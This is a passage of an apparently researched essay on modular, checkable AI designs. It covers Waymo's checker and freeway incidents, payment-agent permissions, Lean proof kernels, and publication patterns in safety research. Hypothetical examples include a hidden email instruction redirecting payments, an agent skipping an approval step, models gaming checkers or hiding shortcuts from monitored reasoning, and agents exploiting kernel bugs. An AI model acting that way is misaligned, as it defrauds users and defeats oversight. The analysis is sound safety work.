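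The newer system, which Waymo described in December 2025, has three main learned parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to locate nearby objects quickly. It produces the system's readable list of objects. The second is a slower model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, this model can suggest turning around. The third uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path.

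The separate checking layer compares each planned path with traffic laws and the limits of physics. It is partly learned, so it is harder to test than a short list of rules. Waymo calls an independent check "non-negotiable" for running driverless cars at scale.

Waymo says it also tried systems without this structure. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). The interview gives no test results for the rejected systems. Axios also points out that strict safety standards would help Waymo commercially, because newer rivals would find them harder to meet.

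### The case for Tesla's and Wayve's approach

Tesla also used to build its driving software from explicit modules. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said in a talk that the company had liked modules because they were easier to debug, but gave them up because "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

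Suppose a delivery truck is blocking a narrow street. A driver decides whether to wait or cross the center line based on how far ahead she can see, how long the truck seems likely to stay, and whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross. A programmer would have to turn these considerations into rules and give each a weight, while a network trained on many human drives can learn to balance them from examples.

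Wayve, a British startup founded in 2017, objects to the amount of hand engineering in the classic approach. It trains a single network for the whole driving task and argues that this lets the system adapt more easily to new cities and conditions. Both companies also appeal to Sutton's bitter lesson and expect their simpler designs to win in the end.

This argument has some support. Waymo itself found that hand-written descriptions of objects left out useful information. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo now uses training to determine much of what its modules pass to each other, which is also the main idea behind UniAD.

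Wayve's system may also be less uniform than the company suggests. Understanding AI noticed that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and suspects that both Tesla and Wayve play down the modular parts of their designs. Wayve has a financial reason to do so, because its promise of a radically different approach helped it raise $1 billion in 2024.

Other carmakers have chosen a middle course. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) of General Motors proposes training a shared network end to end while keeping readable perception outputs and adding hand-written limits on the planned path. Agarwal argues that limits alone are not enough, because engineers also need to find out why a system made a mistake. General Motors is explaining its own product here, but its view closely matches Waymo's.

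### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. They cover 271 million driverless miles, and the difference was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's figure for serious crashes as a 95% reduction.

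The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research group funded by insurers, also found a large difference when it examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

These numbers show that a hybrid system can be safe, but the comparison is with human drivers, not with an end-to-end car. Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not isolate the effect of the software's design either, because Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps made in advance. If Waymo's cars had fewer crashes, the reason might be that lidar can detect pedestrians in the dark, and an end-to-end network with lidar might stop for them too.

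Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. In the insurers' study, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. Waymo uses the same kind of system in each city, so these gaps must come largely from the streets, the traffic and the human drivers in the comparison. Gaps this large could hide a sizable difference between two designs, or make one appear where none exists.

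Waymo has also had failures that its checker did not prevent. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that cars had driven through construction zones. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) describes another incident, in which a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

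The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second such pause of the year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

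A checker can catch only the dangers that its designers planned for and that the car detects. A program that checks for obstacles may classify an empty lane behind a row of cones as safe. Waymo's checker is supposed to cover traffic laws as well, so the repeated incidents suggest a gap in its rules or in how the system recognizes a closed road. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger without fixing either gap. Limits on where a car may drive affect its crash record whatever software it uses.

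### Whether prestige explains the choice of design

The missing baselines fit the claim about prestige better than anything else in this history. Researchers kept comparing learned planners with each other, even though a much older rule could beat those planners in closed loop. If performance alone had guided their choices, more researchers would probably have tested the rule, at least to see how far their planners trailed it.

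There are more ordinary explanations, though. Rule-based planners usually needed a detailed map and exact object positions, which end-to-end systems did not have, so a fair comparison took extra work. Researchers also tend to repeat the tests in earlier papers. The UniAD paper included a simple constant-speed baseline in its tests of forecasting other vehicles' movements, but not in its table of planning results. This looks more like following the custom for each task than avoiding an embarrassing result.

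Expense is a weaker excuse for leaving out the simplest baseline, a planner that drives straight ahead at its current speed. It needs no map and almost no code, and it would have revealed the problem with nuScenes much earlier. But CVPR, the conference that had honored UniAD, accepted Li and colleagues' critique for its 2024 meeting, so the field did not suppress the criticism once people made it.

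Prestige explains less about what companies build. Waymo moved from many small modules toward large learned models, as we would expect if performance drove the choice, but kept a separate checker. General Motors has arrived at a similar design. Both companies advertise their hand-written limits, which they would have little reason to do if they mainly wanted to impress AI researchers.

Liability is a more likely reason for the checks. A crash in simulation lowers a researcher's benchmark score, but after a driverless car crashes on the road, the company may have to pay the victims and persuade a regulator that its other cars are safe, which is easier if engineers can show what went wrong. The company can also quickly lose part of its business, as happened with California's freeway ban.

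Prestige may still matter to investors, who put a billion dollars into Wayve after it promised to do for driving what the leading AI labs had done for language. If Understanding AI is right that Wayve and Tesla understate how modular their systems are, prestige has influenced how these companies describe their cars more than how they build them.

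## What separate, checkable parts do for the safety of language-model systems

Many companies now use language models as agents, which read files, run programs and send messages to carry out a task. A small firm might have an agent that reads its email and pays its suppliers. A fraudster could then send the firm an email with a hidden instruction to pay a new bank account. The model may follow that instruction, because it receives both the firm's instructions and the fraudster's as text.

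The firm could try to train the model to recognize such tricks. It could also build the system so that a fooled model can do little damage. The critics' argument about safety depends on how much protection that structure gives.

### How structure can limit harm

Limited permissions are the most direct protection. The firm can have the email read by a model that has no access to the bank. The model fills in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, and a separate program pays only accounts that a person has approved. A hidden instruction can still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but it cannot approve a new account.

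The form is also an interface that an accountant can inspect and another program can compare with the firm's order. If the firm ordered 40 chairs and the invoice charges for 400, that program can stop the payment even if it wasn't built to detect fraud.

When money goes missing, engineers can tell from the form whether the model misread the invoice or the payment program went wrong, much as they can tell from the log in a modular car which part failed.

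Checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the model misses 10% of false invoices and the comparison program also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1% of false invoices, but if the program misses half of the invoices that the model misses, both miss 5%. A second copy of the same model may therefore add little as a checker, since it will probably make the same mistakes.

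### How structure can fail

Parts that are safe alone can be dangerous together. For example, the firm's first model can read email but cannot post, and the firm might add a second that can post on its website but cannot read email. If both can write on a shared to-do list, the first might copy a customer's address onto it, and the second might publish the address. Each model would pass a safety test if tested alone. Testing combinations takes much more work, because ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

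As in a modular car, an interface between parts can also discard important information. For example, an invoice may have come from a misspelled email address, but the form has no field for recording that.

Hand-written rules miss cases too. A rule that allows payments only to approved accounts does not stop a payment to an approved supplier who sends a false invoice. Similarly, Waymo's checking layer did not keep its cars out of freeway construction zones.

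### A model that writes proofs and a program that checks them

Mathematics has the clearest example of a learned model working with a separate checker. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory do this by hand, but there are too many steps. Lean, the most popular system of this kind among mathematicians, lets them write statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof.

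A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

1. A person writes the statement in Lean: if a and b are even whole numbers, then a + b is even.
2. The model proposes a proof. Since a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, a + b = 2(m + n), which is even.
3. The kernel checks that each line follows from the earlier ones.
4. If the model had written 2mn instead of 2(m + n), the kernel would reject that line and the model could try again.

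Lean's kernel has to reject a bad proof without any help from the software that produced it, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof, even if it guessed. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls the software that prepares proofs for the kernel "untrusted by design" (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

A reliable checker can make an unreliable model very useful. If each attempt at a proof independently has a 1% chance of being correct, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct proof. The kernel accepts correct proofs and rejects the others.

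### From AlphaGeometry to the Riemann hypothesis

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, combines a language model with a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The program deduces everything it can from the problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, the model suggests an addition to the drawing, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time, but the program still makes all the deductions.

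Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, tested the parts separately and together on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students:

| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Rule-based program alone | 14 |
| Rule-based program with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rule-based program with human-written tips | 18 |
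| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The hybrid of language model and rule-based program did best, and most of its advantage over the program alone came from training. Trinh and colleagues had the program generate 100 million theorems and proofs, then trained the language model on them. The program paired with GPT-4, which had no such training, solved only one more problem than the program alone.

AlphaProof applied a similar idea to other kinds of mathematics, using Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs, and each proof that Lean verified became training material for its language model. During the 2024 Olympiad, it also trained on variations of the contest problems that it had generated itself. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this method test-time reinforcement learning. Together with a new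 version of AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people first had to translate the problems by hand, and that some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, Google dropped the checker. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that its new Gemini system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and scored 35 points within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. Olympiad officials graded its answers. OpenAI's system got the same score on the same five problems (Willison, 2025).

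Performance is enough to explain this change, though it could look like the shift from checkable to less checkable methods that critics complain about. The new system solved more problems in less time and needed no translators. The comparison doesn't show that the checker had held AlphaProof back, since the underlying models had also improved for a year.

Proof checkers became more important again in 2026, when AI began to produce proofs too long for anyone to read. People had spent about 20 work-years writing the 500,000 lines of code in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Hales reports that Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalizing a different proof of the theorem, congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

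On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He made the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Volunteers confirmed within about a day that it was correct.

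In mathematics, the race for priority also rewards people for using a proof checker. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that researchers now use one such checker, Lean, as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation. One mathematician held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. But mathematicians valued proof long before they used AI, so other fields may not give checkable work the same respect.

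### What the checker guarantees

If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of the system. The kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one people had in mind.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean's kernel would at least reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

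Mismatches between papers and their formal proofs are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Out of 290 results with code, Buzzard counts about 38 papers whose code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean's kernel had checked the main result.

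The volunteers who examined the Riemann proof therefore asked four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records the answers:

| Question | What they did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Used the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had already examined |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
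| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted it |

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Someone who added an axiom could assume the result instead of proving it. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) lists added axioms among the "cheats" that people need to look for.

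The first question was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained the statement. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, another major theorem that an AI system has formalized. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura found that two unrelated bugs were responsible. The kernel failed to inspect an expression, and the old nanoda accepted that same expression.

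The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared such checking to towing a spare car that breaks down at the same time as the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This suggests that independent checkers help, although these bugs were found by a deliberate search. The Collatz case also shows why independence is hard to keep when a person or an AI can search for a proof that passes every checker.

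Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote it under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, along with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner also used AI to write a version in another programming language.

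Some people worried that AI agents would secretly exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical because he has not seen an agent try it without being asked.

### Why most tasks have no such checker

A mathematical theorem has an exact statement, and checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Alpöge's proof took months of work with Claude, while nanoda checked the complete file in under 28 minutes. By contrast, the firm using the payment agent wants to pay only the invoices it owes, but no formula defines which ones those are, so its engineers have to settle for substitutes, such as a list of approved accounts.

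A checker that only approximates what people want becomes less reliable as the task gets harder. Say that a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in 1,000:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but on the hardest task, correct answers are so rare that nearly everything it accepts is a mistake. Training a model to satisfy such a checker could make this worse, since the model may learn which mistakes the checker accepts.

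A program that sorts lists can pass 20 tests by storing the 20 answers, but stored answers cannot prove that it sorts every list correctly. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, a researcher who has led a British program on verified AI, argues for this reason that a trusted proof-checking kernel is harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests. The specification still has to be complete. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. Engineers also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

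### Agents as hybrid systems

The systems companies sell already combine language models with many other parts. Zaharia and colleagues, in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024), argued that developers were increasingly getting their best results this way. Their definition, quoted in *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems* (2025), covers any system that "tackles complex tasks using multiple interacting components", such as several models, a search program or other tools.

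Zaharia and colleagues imagined a model that solves 30% of the problems in a programming contest. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35%. Generating many answers with the same model and testing each one might raise it to 80%.

Programming agents now work much like this. The model edits some code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Many agents run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits which files and websites they can reach, and ask a person before taking risky steps. People also use sandboxes when they check AI's work. Buzzard put Anthropic's 13 million lines of AI-generated code in one before trying to compile them, because the code could in theory delete his files.

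These products are evidence that engineering with separate parts is not neglected in general. But most of the parts in Zaharia and colleagues' example are meant to get more answers right, so companies have a reason to add them even if they care little about safety. The critics could still be right that companies put too little effort into parts that prevent harm without making the product more capable.

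Some separate parts also disappear as models improve. In 2024, experts translated Olympiad problems into Lean, but by 2026 general-purpose models could formalize whole theorems. The bitter lesson would predict this for parts that add skill. The kernel has stayed separate because its independence from the model is why people trust it.

The narrower claim needs a test like the one that compared the driving system Mosaic with and without its checker. Researchers could give the same language model the same office tasks with and without permissions and checks, then compare the harm done at equal rates of completed work.

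### Readable reasoning as an interface

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer or act. This gives engineers something to inspect in a system that is otherwise hard to interpret. If a payment agent writes that it will skip the approval step to save time, a person or a second model can stop it.

Written reasoning is a weaker interface than the invoice form. The payment program receives only the form, so anything that affects the payment has to appear there. But a language model's answer can depend on calculations inside the network that never appear in its written reasoning, so the text may leave out the real cause of a decision.

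Training can make a model's written reasoning more or less useful for safety checks. If developers penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, the model may stop taking the shortcut, or it may only stop mentioning it. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward clear explanations, so the reasoning could drift into a shorthand that people cannot follow. Developers could also have the model pass lists of numbers between its steps instead of words. These lists can carry more information, as they do between UniAD's driving modules, but people would need another way to interpret them.

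Developers can help keep a model's reasoning readable by leaving it out of what they reward and using it only to detect problems. They can also test readability regularly, for example by planting a known fault and measuring how often a reader notices it. They may lose some performance this way if a less readable method works better. Competition over products could then push companies away from readable reasoning even if nobody gained prestige from the change.

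### Proposals for safety through structure

Eric Drexler proposed one of the broadest plans of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, each with a limited task, a budget and a deadline, rather than a single agent with long-term goals. One service might design a bridge, while others looked for faults in the design and people decided whether to build it. The plan limits what each service can do and makes it harder for one bad service to mislead everybody.

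Gwern Branwen's older essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* objects on economic grounds that customers will prefer systems that choose their own actions, because these will often be faster and more useful than tools that wait for a person. Today's agents partly support both writers. They usually work on limited tasks, as Drexler expected, but companies keep giving them longer tasks and more freedom. Drexler's report was an argument rather than an experiment, and the institute that published it closed in 2024.

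*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, tries to extend the idea of a proof checker to the physical world. The approach requires a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will meet that specification.

Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid, whose frequency has to stay close to 50 hertz. In the world model, the controller halves any deviation from 50 each second, and then a disturbance adds at most 0.1 hertz in either direction. The specification requires that the deviation never exceed 0.2 hertz. If the deviation is 0.2 or less now, halving it leaves at most 0.1, and the disturbance can bring it back to 0.2 at most. The same argument applies to every later second, so a grid that starts within the limit stays there. Anyone can check this short proof, even if the controller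 took weeks to train.

The guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. A power station that shut down unexpectedly might cause a disturbance of 0.3 hertz, and the deviation could then reach 0.4. Andrew Dickson raised this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that people cannot model most serious AI threats accurately enough to prove much about them. An electricity grid is relatively easy to model because engineers already have good equations for it, but there are none for how a persuasive message will affect a voter.

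Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on similar ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI program. Longterm Wiki, quoting the agency's page, gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan was to build a gatekeeper, an AI that would check other systems before they acted. ARIA said success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical setting.

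The plan has since changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA canceled a phase in which a dedicated team would have developed specialized AI for the program. Dalrymple said he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis, that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

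The program is due to end in late 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall like this is much easier to specify than the safety of a general-purpose AI. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. That already happened with OpenAI's mathematics papers.

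Performance explains the program's history better than prestige does. Its leaders wanted checkable systems, but they stopped funding specialized models because general ones were improving so quickly. Money also limits what they can do, since their entire budget is under 1% of what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI research in 2022 alone.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would produce theories that might explain the available data. Another would use all of those theories, weighted by plausibility, to estimate the probability of an event.

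The Scientist AI could check another AI's actions. Suppose a proposed action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm if one theory is right and a 20% chance if another is right, and the theories have a 70% and a 30% chance of being right, respectively. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%. If the limit were 1%, the Scientist AI would block the action, while a checker that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

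The result depends on whether the probabilities are accurate and whether the list of theories includes the dangerous possibility. Someone might also easily undo the separation between understanding and action by repeatedly asking a good predictor which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out its answers. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors.

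Both parts of a Scientist AI would be large learned networks, so engineers could not check them line by line as they can check a short rule. Bengio's reputation could still help the project attract researchers, since his work on deep learning has made him one of the most cited scientists in any field.

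## Which safety approaches get published and rewarded

Safety research, once rare at the leading AI conferences, is now a regular part of them. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. It counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The largest proportional increase came between 2023 and 2024, when the count rose from 160 to 580.

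Silva and Oduro wanted to show that safety research leaves out racial harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, 8 mention race and none name Black communities. They argue that the field treats harm to some people as a catastrophe and harm to others as mere bias.

Their data also show which technical approaches reach the conferences:

| Approach | What researchers do | Papers | Share of safety papers |
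|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study a network's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find out what makes it misbehave | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to act as people intend | 398 | 18.2% |
| Safeguards | Add protections such as filters | 124 | 5.7% |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of systems that pursue goals | 37 | 1.7% |
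| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause some | 2 | 0.1% |

The three most common approaches make up 72% of the papers. All three take a learned model as given and try to understand, break or improve it. Safeguards and control, which are closer to surrounding a model with separate checks, together make up less than 6%.

Interpretability research complicates this apparent support for the critics. It aims to let people inspect networks that nobody designed to be readable, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, calls one branch of it "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field." So if prestige influences what safety researchers work on, it leads many of them to try to make end-to-end systems easier to check.

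About 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics, which are scores that a program calculates. Only 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one, compared with nearly 5% of AI ethics papers in each case. Automated scores can measure harm well, as they did in the simulated drives with and without Mosaic's checker. They are less useful for showing whether a check still works after customers and attackers have had a year to get around it.

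### What the count leaves out

Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. They then used a second model to check whether safety was one of the paper's main goals, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

To test this second step, they had a model from another company repeat it on a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time, but both accepted most papers, so they would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

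κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.46, which indicates only moderate reliability and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 72% of the time. One of the two authors reviewed 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 29 of them. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size could hardly account for the rise from 34 papers to 1,282.

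The definition of safety matters more. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow one, based on the policies of the companies that build the most advanced models. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for keywords on a wider range of harms, including hate speech and false information. By their count, safety's share of papers at leading conferences rose much more gradually, from 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025.

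Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, company reports and work that researchers post online without peer review. They counted only 28 papers on control, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities and biological risks combined, although such dangers are a large part of the public case for safety research. People who study these subjects may find it hard to turn their work into conference papers, or may not be trying to.

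### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

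Other researchers cite this work heavily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Across all their papers on generative AI, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22, so a student who wants to be cited has a reason to study what the companies study. As with company papers in general, fame is only one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the companies have access to models that outsiders cannot train or examine.

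Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for high-stakes uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and false information. Only 4% of the company papers mentioned any of them. The researchers blame commercial incentives, since a company that publishes evidence of harm may invite lawsuits. They also blame a philosophy that puts extreme future risks ahead of present ones.

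The universities did only slightly better, at 6%, although they have no such products to protect. This may be because companies keep the records of how people use their models, so professors who want to study harm in daily use often lack the data.

Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, in which separate programs screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Companies use such filters widely despite the shortage of papers. Their engineers may keep quiet to avoid helping attackers, or they may see little to gain from writing a paper about a filter. Prestige could explain only the second reason.

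Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why researchers favor studying some harms over others: regulation, company profits, how easy a harm is to identify, how easy it is to make progress, and the industry's influence on universities. They say the list is based heavily on their own perception. It does not include prestige, though they connect easy progress with academics' need to publish.

### Attacks and defenses

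In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field gives more credit for attacks than for defenses. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. If Zhang is right, people who design programs that check a model's output should worry, because those programs are defenses.

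That ratio depends heavily on which overviews Zhang included. It was 1.40 before Zhang removed duplicates. Leaving out one overview of attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, would lower it to 1.10. Leaving out an overview of one kind of defense, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers, would raise it to 1.92.

The differences between conferences are more informative:

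| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers for each defense paper |
|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 2.10 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |

The general AI conferences, including some of the most prestigious in the field, published more defenses than attacks, so a general dislike of defensive work is probably not why separate checks are rare in their safety papers.

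Zhang's best explanation for the imbalance elsewhere is that attack and defense papers face different standards. An attack has to work once, while reviewers expect a defense to withstand every attack they can think of. A defense with a 90% chance of surviving each of ten independent attacks will survive all ten only 35% of the time. An attacker with a 10% chance of breaking each of ten systems will break at least one 65% of the time, and one may be enough for a paper.

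This would discourage work on defenses even if everyone admired them. Cost also discourages it, because a student can demonstrate some attacks with cheap laboratory equipment, while defending against them requires a company to redesign its chips. Zhang also thinks, but does not measure, that attacks keep their prestige longer because people see a new weakness as a discovery and a defense as a temporary repair.

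Attack research may also deserve more attention in a young field, because engineers cannot defend against dangers they don't know about. Zhang replies that the gap widened from 2017 to 2022, when the field was maturing. But new kinds of models kept appearing in those years, so there were new weaknesses to find.

### The split between safety and ethics

AI safety researchers seldom work with AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination, privacy and other harms that AI is already causing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) found that 83.1% of the co-author links in a network built from 6,442 papers joined people in the same field. Working together could help safety researchers, because ethics researchers do more of the audits and studies of deployed systems that safety papers lack.

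Other results from the same study suggest the division is less severe. Roytburg and Miller assigned papers to each field partly by keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

They also warn that the link between the two fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network.

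Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, included papers that 35 labs and individual researchers had posted outside conferences. They used a language model to judge how seriously each of about 3,500 AI ethics and safety papers dealt with the other field, and 95.4% barely did so. This need not indicate hostility, since someone who has found a faster way to test a robot's balance has little reason to discuss bias in hiring. Open rejection of the other field appeared in only 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers.

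Roytburg and Miller think the barriers between fields are mostly social and institutional. Prestige may be one of them, since each field has its own conferences and idea of good evidence. A safety researcher who spends a year auditing a hospital's AI system may have trouble impressing reviewers who expect a benchmark score. But people also tend to write papers with nearby colleagues who know the same methods, and researchers cannot separate these causes by counting co-authors.

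### Formal verification and system safety

The most useful number for the critics' argument would be the share of safety research that goes into checkable designs. Two established fields, formal verification and system-safety engineering, specialize in these. System-safety engineering, which is used for aircraft, studies how accidents arise from the way a system's parts, operators and procedures work together.

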